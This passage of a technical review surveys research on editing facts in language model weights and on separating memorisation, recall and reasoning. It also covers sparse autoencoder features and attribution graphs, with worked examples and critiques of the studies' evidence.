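Cohen and colleagues, who created the benchmark, found that the editing methods of the time often failed to carry a change through to related facts. This may be because of the order in which the model recalls facts. ROME attaches the new answer to the key that the model computes at the end of the subject's name. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince", and the model may not work out who the founder is until after the edited layer.

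The same reasoning applies to reversed questions. Meng and colleagues report that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. In ordinary training, too, models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is known as the reversal curse. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds more generally that models have more trouble recalling facts when a question uses different wording or order from the text they learned from.

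Edits also change facts that should stay the same. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on seemingly unrelated facts whose representations happen to be close. The ROME formula shows how the second kind arises. For any other key $k$, the output of the edited matrix changes by

$$(\hat W - W)k = \Lambda\,\big((C^{-1}k_*)^\top k\big)$$

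which is zero only if $k$ is perpendicular to $C^{-1}k_*$. In a memory that stores many facts in overlapping directions, most keys will miss this condition by a little.

Small errors accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts the output for some unrelated fact by 1% of its length. If the shifts point in random directions, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of edits, so 100 edits move the output by about 10% and 10,000 by about 100%. If they all point the same way, 100 edits move it by 100%. Barez and colleagues report that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, substantially harmed models' general abilities, but that newer methods such as AlphaEdit (2025) and CrispEdit (2026) have largely reduced the damage. AlphaEdit restricts each update to directions that the keys of other facts barely use, which keeps the change in the formula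 above close to zero.

Better protection for other facts doesn't solve the problem of implied facts, and could make it worse. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model's output about that sibling's brothers should change to include Prince. But this fact is about someone else and has its own key, so a method that preserves the output for every other key will keep it from changing. Neither the weights nor the keys indicate which neighbouring facts follow from the edited one, so an editor has to supply that information separately.

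### Erasing a concept from the weights

Removing a whole topic avoids part of this difficulty, because nobody needs to keep the facts in it consistent. PISCES, a 2025 method that Barez and colleagues describe, erases a concept such as bomb-making. It picks out the directions corresponding to the concept from those that a sparse autoencoder has learned. It then looks for these directions in the value vectors $v_i$ of the feed-forward layers. Where it finds them, it reverses their sign, rebuilds the vector and writes it back into the weights.

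Barez and colleagues report that PISCES lowers accuracy on questions about the concept almost to chance, preserves general abilities, and is considerably more selective than earlier methods. This is better evidence of removal than a ROME edit provides, because the change affects every input that activates those value vectors, instead of only inputs that match one subject's key. However, PISCES does not change the attention weights, where Geva and colleagues also found links between subjects and answers. Near-chance accuracy suggests that any such links are not enough to answer the test questions, though further training might strengthen them.

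### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Most tests of editing check whether a model can produce an answer, but a model can fail to produce an answer that it would recognise as correct. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, measured when each ability appears. They invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. They tested recall by asking for the cure. They tested recognition by asking whether Hoibalbali was the cure and whether a wrong candidate was, so that a model could not score well by always saying yes.

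All eight models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. For a period, the models reliably recognised facts that they could hardly ever recall, and the training loss did not show when this period began or ended. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed in the smaller Phi-4 model. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

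They then replaced the answers in the training sentences and continued training. The models switched to the new answer and almost never gave the old one. But when asked about each answer separately, they accepted both as correct. Testing only the models' output would have suggested that the old fact was gone. These updates came from ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't show whether rank-one edits also leave the old answer recognisable, but it is a good reason to check.

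The models learned all these facts through fine-tuning, and Davidson and colleagues did not repeat the experiment during pretraining. Results were similar for real facts. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 could supply the final score in 50% of cases, but accepted the correct score in 80% and rejected an incorrect one in 88%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that the share of facts models have encoded differs by only about 5 points between the least and most viewed Wikipedia pages, but the share of those encoded facts they can recall directly differs far more.

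A single association that varies in strength could produce these results, so they don't show that models keep separate stores for recognition and recall. Suppose training has made the right answer 20 times as likely as any one wrong answer. A model choosing between the right answer and one wrong one will be right 20/21 of the time, or about 95%. If there are 999 wrong answers to choose from, it will be right only 20/1,019 of the time, or about 2%. If the ratio reaches 10,000, recall rises to about 91% and the gap shrinks to about 9 percentage points. Training on other material would lower the ratio and damage recall first. An old answer could also remain much stronger than an arbitrary wrong one while being much weaker than its replacement. This is only a rough model, because a yes-or-no question is not quite a choice between two answers. Davidson and colleagues leave the internal mechanism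 open.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that a model can learn a fact and the way to retrieve it at different times. The researchers trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on invented pairs, such as a person and their mother, joined by a meaningless token instead of words. After 20 passes through the data, the model answered only 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs correctly. The researchers then trained it for one pass on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, using a single normal wording. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to 76%. The second stage contained no information about those pairs, so the model must have already stored them and then learned only how to retrieve them when asked ordinary questions.

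Later training can also weaken retrieval. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) fine-tuned a model for a specialised domain and found that its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. The model's scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, so this comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the facts it had stopped recalling.

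### Whether a fact is a unit

The edits reported here do not change the answer to every question that depends on the edited fact, whatever its form or direction, as they would if the network held each fact as a single unit. The networks seem to contain associations that lead from the wording of a subject to its properties, vary in strength, and are spread over several layers and attention heads. "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" express the same fact but depend on at least partly different associations in the model. For direct questions, a researcher can override one association with little effect on related subjects, so facts can be changed separately in a limited sense.

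The matrix that ROME adds is a unit in the full sense, but one that the experimenter put there. Anyone who has kept a copy can subtract it and restore the original weights exactly, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that its rank-one form can reveal which layer was edited. The original association between the Space Needle and Seattle came from many small training steps, each of which could change weights throughout the network, and none of these studies found a single piece of the weights that one could subtract to remove that association.

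## Verbatim recall, factual recall and reasoning in the weights

Language models can state a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, in many wordings. They can also recite some passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation, and reason about material that appears only in the prompt. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to separate these abilities by splitting weight matrices into components and removing the ones that matter least across ordinary text. They removed many components at once without specifying what the model should forget, whereas ROME changes one chosen fact.

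*Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, connects their work to a suggestion by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. He thinks models might improve if someone could remove some of their knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

Loss curvature measures how quickly the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss is at a minimum along some direction, a step of size $\delta$ in that direction raises it by about $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\delta^2$, where $c$ is the curvature. Earlier studies had found high curvature for individual memorised examples. Reciting a passage verbatim depends on some weights having fairly exact values, so a small change to them can ruin the recitation.

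Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over a large sample of text, which gives the opposite result. Suppose part of a layer has one output and two inputs, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The first input has size 1 in each of 1,000 passages. The second is 4.5 in one memorised passage and 0 in the rest. Changing a weight moves the output in proportion to that weight's input, so if the loss has a curvature of 1 with respect to the output, its curvature along each weight is the square of that weight's input.

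| | Curvature along $w_1$ | Curvature along $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| memorised passage | 1 | 20.25 |
| each of the other 999 passages | 1 | 0 |
| average of all 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

Changing $w_2$ by 0.5 raises the loss on the memorised passage by about 2.5, enough to lower the probability of a token from 90% to about 7%, but raises the average loss by only 0.0025. The same change to $w_1$ raises the loss on every passage by 0.125. The steepest direction for the memorised passage is therefore the flattest on average. Adding more memorised passages would barely change this if each relied on its own direction. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) uses a similar idea in a linear-regression model, where one block of inputs works like a barcode. This block is uninformative across the population but correlated with errors in the labels.

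### Ordering the weight directions

A full table of curvatures would need a row and a column for every weight, which is impossible for a model with billions of them. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix $W$. If $x$ is the vector that enters $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it, then

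$$A = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad F \approx G \otimes A$$

Here $F$ is the curvature, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text, and $\otimes$ means that each entry of $G$ multiplies the whole of $A$. The researchers computed $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens. They obtained $g$ by sampling the next token from the model's own predictions, so they did not need to know which passages the model had memorised.

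Each of the two matrices has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. For a direction $v_j$ of $A$, the eigenvalue $\mu_j$ is the average squared size of the input along it. For a direction $u_i$ of $G$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output along it. Together they split $W$ into components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

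The curvature of component $(i, j)$ is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. It is high if text often activates $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to $u_i$.

The edit ranks the components by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the remaining $C_{ij}$ to zero. In the example with two weights, $w_1$ alone accounts for 98% of the total, so the edit sets $w_2$ to zero. If $w_1$ were 0.5 and $w_2$ were 0.8, the output for an ordinary passage would stay at 0.5, while the output for the memorised passage would fall from 4.1 to 0.5.

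*AI Engram* (2026) points out that K-FAC treats the layers as independent of one another and, within a layer, the inputs as independent of the gradients. Real networks satisfy neither assumption exactly. The ordering was still somewhat related to memorisation in OLMo-2 7B, the study's main model. At the input of layer 22, memorised text activated the bottom half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, and other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Both kinds of text activated directions at both ends of the ordering.

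### What the edit removes

OLMo-2's developers have published its training data, so researchers can check whether the model is reciting a passage from it. Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages for which the model, given 64 tokens, predicted the next 48 exactly. They used half of these to choose settings and the other half for testing. They also tested the model on 512 famous quotations whose last eight tokens it could supply, and did not use these at any stage of the editing. The edit changed two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of layers 23 to 25.

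They compared it with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet is a supervised method that learns which individual weights to switch off by raising the loss on a list of memorised passages while keeping it low on other text. The second alternative uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which orders a matrix's directions by how much the matrix amplifies them and requires no text. The edit deletes the directions that are amplified least.

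| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |

The quotations are the more interesting test because they show whether a method suppresses memorized text beyond the listed passages. BalancedSubnet mostly did not, and it damaged the text it did suppress. After the prompt "'Heaven' is what I cannot", the original model continues Emily Dickinson's poem with "reach". The curvature-edited model writes "go! The Earth—is what I know!", while BalancedSubnet repeats the word "measure" over and over.

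SVD did about as well as the curvature edit on the 7B model, at a slightly lower perplexity, so these results don't show that curvature is the property that matters. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular directions may happen to line up with the directions of high and low curvature, but they did not test this directly. The curvature edit did better on the 1B version of OLMo-2, where it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

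The edit raises the 7B model's perplexity considerably. The unedited 1B model has a perplexity of 23.19 on the same text, so the edit removes most of the advantage in perplexity that the 7B model had from its greater size. The method also involves some supervision. Ordering the components requires no list of memorised passages, but the researchers used such a list to choose which layers to edit.

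Some of the memorised text can still be recovered. When the researchers changed the position of the prompts, the edited model's average exact match with the memorised text doubled, from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have erased anything, and expect that further training could bring memorised text back. The edited model also still recites the opening of the United States Constitution, perhaps because the passage is very common in the training data. In the example with two weights, if 200 of the 1,000 passages had used the second input, the average curvature along $w_2$ would have been about 4, and the edit would have kept $w_2$.

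### From logic to arithmetic

Merullo and colleagues then ran the edited model on standard benchmarks. The table gives its scores as a percentage of the original model's.

| Kind of task | Score kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| arithmetic | 66–74% |
| recitation | 3–16% |

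TriviaQA gives the cleanest contrast because it can be run with and without a source text. After the edit, accuracy fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without a text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% with the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt. The edited model can evidently still understand such questions and find answers in a text. Much of the loss must therefore be in retrieval from the weights.

Some of the reasoning scores are not very informative because the original model did hardly better than guessing, so the edit could not have lowered them much. In one puzzle, people swap objects and the model has to say who ends up with what. The original model scored 34.8% with three objects and 15.2% with seven. A puzzle about who is lying is better evidence, since accuracy was 82.4% before the edit and 82.8% after it. On Boolean expressions, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2%, but the paper's example of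 an improved answer is unconvincing. Both models wrongly evaluate "False or not (True)" as true, and a second change in the edited model's working happens to lead to the right answer.

The damage to arithmetic can be very specific. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model sets out the same steps as the original model and correctly finds 80 and 160, but then writes 20 + 80 + 160 = 220 instead of 260. On the full benchmark of such problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On harder, university-level questions, accuracy in mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while accuracy in computer science stayed at about 26%.

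Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its sums. Another possibility is that exact calculation relies on precise machinery that the model seldom uses for ordinary text. Average curvature cannot distinguish the two, because a component that implements a general method of addition will still have low curvature if few passages contain sums. The method ranks components by how widely the model uses them across text, which is only a rough guide to whether they implement rules.

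By the same reasoning, accuracy should fall more on rare facts than on common ones, and it did. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78% of its original value. Accuracy on the largest city of a country or the lead singer of a band changed by only a few points. The frequency ranking is approximate because the researchers inferred it from how an earlier OLMo model represents each relation.

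BalancedSubnet suppressed recitation of the training passages almost as well as the curvature edit did, but the model still scored 76.6% on TriviaQA and 61.0% on the word problems. A model can therefore stop reciting particular passages without losing as many facts or as much arithmetic as it does under the curvature edit. That edit causes its losses by removing rarely used components in bulk, so those losses don't necessarily mean that facts, arithmetic and recitation depend on the same components.

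### Recall and reasoning by layer

The curvature edit harms recall and mostly spares reasoning. A double dissociation also requires an intervention with the opposite effect. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of intervention in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*. They compared the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions and on puzzles, such as working out the grammar of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. They then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that seemed specialised for one or the other. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%, while disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of random components lowered each by 2%.

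These figures are much weaker evidence than they appear. The data set has only 30 questions of each kind, so a drop of 15 percentage points would amount to four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions could also be answered by recall, such as which continent Paris is in, given that Paris is in France and France is in Europe.

The claim about location is weaker still. The paper's abstract places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the layers consistently specialised for reasoning were 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, and those for recall included 17, 19 and 25. The abstract also refers to three model families, but the experiments used only one. Han and colleagues' lesion experiments on 46 tasks are much better evidence that reasoning has its own components, though those tasks did not include verbatim recitation.

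### Memories that build on the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found that damaging models' general abilities also damaged their memorised answers, so recitation and reasoning did not rely on entirely separate machinery. They trained small transformers on problems with known rules and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers, which the models could only memorise. One task was to add two four-digit numbers. The other was to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding Adam's mentor and then that person's crush.

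The addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the correct sum for almost all the examples with wrong labels, although it had never seen those answers. It later switched to the wrong answers but kept computing the correct ones. Applying the final matrix to the output of the third of its four layers gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%. After the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

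The other task shows that the memorised answers depend on the general computation. A model could memorise a wrong answer to the question about Adam without identifying his mentor. But Du and colleagues found that the model recalled substantially fewer wrong answers after they erased the mentor from its representations, by deleting every direction from which a linear probe could identify that person. Its accuracy on new questions fell even further.

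The addition model showed how the network had fitted an exception. Before memorisation, one neuron was active for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. When the network memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028 (really 7564), this neuron's activation for that problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern changed little. The researchers then replaced the finished model's feed-forward activations with those of an earlier copy, saved before memorisation began. The memorised answers largely disappeared, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

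The memories therefore depend on the general computation, but undoing them can leave it intact. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' findings in language models, and even closer to their results with an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Before the curvature edit, the classifier gave the memorised label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true one for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The edit added no information about the true labels, so the network must already have contained most of what it needed to find them.

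A passage of prose has no correct answer for a model to work out, but its grammar and topic can help predict its words. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) found that many tokens in a recited passage do not depend on the prompt words that trigger the recitation. For instance, a closing bracket depends on the opening one, and a direct object depends on its verb. The model encodes the information that does come from the trigger words abstractly, across many tokens and mostly in the middle layers. It may therefore memorise only some of the words and fill in the others as it would in any text.

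A model can recite some passages while storing hardly any of their text. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) sorted passages that Pythia models could recite into those whose endings are largely predictable from their beginnings, such as lists and repeated templates, and those the model must recall. They then trained image-recognition networks to identify the type of passage from the language model's attention patterns. The networks distinguished guessed, recalled and unmemorised passages with an F1 score of at least 89% for each (F1 combines false alarms and misses). With an earlier set of four categories, the worst class scored 64.7%. Guessing relied more on attention in the lower layers, and recall on attention between neighbouring words in the upper layers.

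Given these findings, an edit could reduce exact recitation from 99.9% to 3.4% by disrupting a few memorised words per passage, even if most of the computation that produces the passage remained. One wrong word makes a 48-token passage fail the test, and it may cause further errors in the rest of the continuation.

### One learner for a rule and its exceptions

English verbs present the same problem on a small scale, since "jumped" follows a rule and "went" has to be memorised. Linguists have long argued about whether one mechanism can handle both. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse learners simple enough for exact mathematics. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers. Most training labels follow a rule, which is whether a hidden weighted sum of the input is positive or negative.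 A fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are coin flips, which stand for facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and return the stored label for every fact, without being told which labels are which.

A learner that can only compute a weighted sum of the inputs does badly at one task or the other, however strongly the training penalises large weights. Kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between an input and the stored examples, can do both:

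$$f(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu K(\rho_\nu), \qquad K(\rho) = a\rho + b\rho^2$$

Here $\rho_\nu$ is the similarity between $x$ and training example $\nu$, and $w_\nu$ is a learned coefficient. Farné and colleagues prove that, for large $d$, only two properties of the function $K$ affect the errors, so this simple form can represent a wide range of functions.

Unrelated inputs made of thousands of random numbers have similarities close to 0, while a stored example has a similarity of 1 with itself. At a similarity of 0.02, the first term is $0.02a$ and the second is only $0.0004b$. The prediction for a new input therefore comes almost entirely from the first term, which adds up weak evidence about the rule from all the examples. The second term matters when the input is a stored example, because it then adds $w_\nu b$ from that example alone.

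With a squared-error loss, the best balance between the terms is

$$\frac{b}{a} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This ratio is about 0.94 if a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.3 if half are. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and makes as few errors on new inputs as any $K$ allows with this loss. If a tenth of the labels are facts and there are about 2.2 training examples for each of the $d$ numbers, it is wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, and no method could get below 20.1%. If $b$ is smaller, the learner can match this error only with a penalty on large weights that makes it forget some facts. If $b$ is larger, it recalls all the facts but learns the rule less accurately.

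The formula also shows that two functions can be separable without being stored in separate places. Deleting the second term after training would hardly affect predictions for new inputs, but it would impair recall of facts. Yet each learned coefficient $w_\nu$ multiplies both terms, so it contributes to both the rule and the facts.

Memorising the facts may still increase error on new inputs when data are plentiful. With 100 times as many examples, these learners' error on new inputs falls by a factor of about 10, while the lowest possible error falls by a factor of about 100. Farné and colleagues prove the slower rate for squared error and have numerical evidence for it with another common loss. They do not know whether any neural network can reach the faster rate while memorising the facts.

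The theory assumes a fixed measure of similarity, whereas a neural network learns its own features. To test the effect of learned features, the researchers trained networks on correctly labelled photographs of cats and dogs, together with 1,228 photographs of cars, each randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". They then froze the features and refitted only the last layer, with different penalties on its weights. The last layer that best classified new cats and dogs failed to reproduce many of the car labels when the features were random and untrained, but reproduced all of them when the features came from a trained four-layer network. Nobody has yet explained how training produces such features, or shown whether the number of layers made the difference.

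## Sparse dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each of a model's representations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for, whereas most of the methods described so far start from a category the researcher has chosen, such as verb agreement or the location of a landmark, and look for the part of the model that handles it. If a model's features are in superposition, the dictionary might separate them.

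### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be the representation of one token at one layer. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of activations, $z$, with one number for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder turns this list back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one entry. Researchers call the entries features, although it takes further tests to show that an entry corresponds to anything the model uses. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise the average over many tokens of

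$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activation, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each token with few features. The directions have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could double the length of every direction and halve every activation, which would halve the penalty without making the description sparser.

In a simple example, each representation $h$ has two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for legal language, (0, 1) for French and (0.6, 0.8) for recipes. The encoder computes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, multiplies it by 5, subtracts 4, and sets negative results to zero.

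| Representation | Dot products | Activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.6 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.8 | 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The autoencoder recovers three features from two dimensions. But 0.6 of "legal" plus 0.8 of "French" reconstructs the last vector just as well as the recipe feature does. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.14 for that combination and 0.10 for the recipe feature alone, so the autoencoder uses the recipe feature even if the text was a French contract. In that case the sparsest description is wrong, as it was for the two-neuron network.

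The sparsity penalty also makes activations too small. For the recipe vector, the loss at activation $z$ is $(1 - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which is lowest at $z = 0.95$ instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this. A top-k autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature.

The features come without labels, so a person or another language model labels each one by reading the passages that activate it most and proposing a description, such as "legal language". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) regard a label based only on selected examples as weak evidence. A better test is whether the description predicts when the feature will be active in new text, including passages that almost fit it. Other labels describe a feature's effect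 on the output, which can differ from what activates it. For example, a feature that responds to French text may not make the model write French.

In October 2023, Anthropic published a dictionary for a single-layer transformer in its online journal, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Its 2024 dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, showed that the method could work on a much larger scale. They also led to a public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude, in which researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model kept mentioning the bridge (Willison, 2025).

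### From features to a computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector at one point in the network, but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder replaces a feed-forward layer. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has an encoder, a sparsity rule and a decoder, but it takes the layer's input and learns to reproduce the layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones.

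In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, another of Anthropic's commercial models. They replaced the feed-forward layers with the transcoder to create a replacement model. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns at their values in the original model and added error terms to cover the remaining difference between the two models.

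With attention and the rescaling steps fixed, features affect one another linearly. If an earlier feature has activation $z_s$ and writes along $d_s$, and a later feature on the same token reads along $w_t$, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot w_t)$$

In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and the edges are contributions like this one. Researchers remove the weak nodes and edges, then group related features by hand.

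One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that make the model more likely to name a capital, and the two paths combine to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin exists alongside this two-step reasoning.

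Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the say-a-capital features but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

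Part of this apparent double dissociation within one sentence follows from the method. The interventions hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers, which the method does not guarantee.

The graphs also leave out a lot. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers replaced all the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model with a transcoder's output, without error terms, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts.

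### The opposite of "small"

When Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The computation combines an operation (finding an opposite), a concept (smallness) and an output language. If these are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two.

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the word for "cold" in that language, and replacing the language features produced the opposite of "small" in another language. For this task, the model seems to find the opposite in a form that is largely independent of language and then choose the word, rather than keep a separate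 dictionary of opposites for each language.

The shared features, however, have stronger direct connections to English words, while output in other languages relies more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default. Removing the language features might therefore leave a model that answers in English rather than one with no output language.

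Successful swaps don't completely prove that the model normally works this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, which a network with two units can illustrate. The first unit is +1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, but the output would change if it moved. A French prompt gives (1, 0) and an English one (−1, 0). Now replace the French vector's component along the direction (1, 1) with the English one:

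$$(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, -0.5) = (0, -1)$$

The second unit is now −1, which changes the output through a route the model never uses on its own. The appropriate answers in the antonym experiment show that the swapped features can control the result, but an experimenter would have to check the intermediate steps to rule out such a route.

### Who sorts the features

Researchers have found dictionary features that respond to tense or syntactic roles, to topics such as pre-eclampsia (a dangerous condition in pregnancy), and to places such as Texas. Others are closer to behaviour, such as features for refusing a request, a planned rhyme or a character trait.

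Training an autoencoder produces a long, unordered list of features, not one sorted into these kinds, because the loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. Researchers label the features, or have a language model do it, and decide which ones belong together. For example, in a prompt about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, Lindsey and colleagues grouped features that were most active on the word "pre-eclampsia" with others that responded to its symptoms or to any discussion of the condition. When they suppressed the whole group, the model's suggested question changed from one about vision to one about appetite, which fits a different diagnosis.

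Some features do not fit any one category. Lindsey and colleagues found one that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model has to predict when an observation ended, and in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so the model can predict the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature could count as arithmetic, memorised knowledge or part of the model's knowledge of journals, and the dictionary does not specify which.

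Single facts are also hard to remove using a dictionary of features. The Dallas graph has features for Dallas and Texas, but the fact that Dallas is in Texas lies in the connection between them. Deleting either feature would affect every statement about that place. A dictionary is therefore better suited to removing a topic, as PISCES does.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-labelled feature may not cover everything its label suggests. One reason is splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" may split into separate features for investment banks and river banks, which is an improvement, but it may also split into detectors for particular words or contexts. The features therefore depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

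Absorption is more misleading. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "s" that fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If "starts with s" and "is the word *short*" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1, describing the token with two features incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. The autoencoder can instead learn one direction halfway between them and give it an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which keeps the reconstruction perfect and reduces the penalty to $1.41\lambda$.

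The general feature then has gaps that are not apparent from its label. Deleting it to remove the model's knowledge of first letters would leave that knowledge intact for "short" and any other word with its own feature. A probe trained on labelled words can expose the gaps, but a good probe already provides a direction for the property.

According to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never or hardly ever activate. Better training reduces the number of such features. Splitting and absorption are harder to avoid because the sparsity rule can favour them.

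### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random values, so a different seed can produce a different dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than 50% of features stay the same. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears across seeds. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the seventh layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order so that only the starting values differed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on any token.

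Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. The results depended on the sparsity rule.

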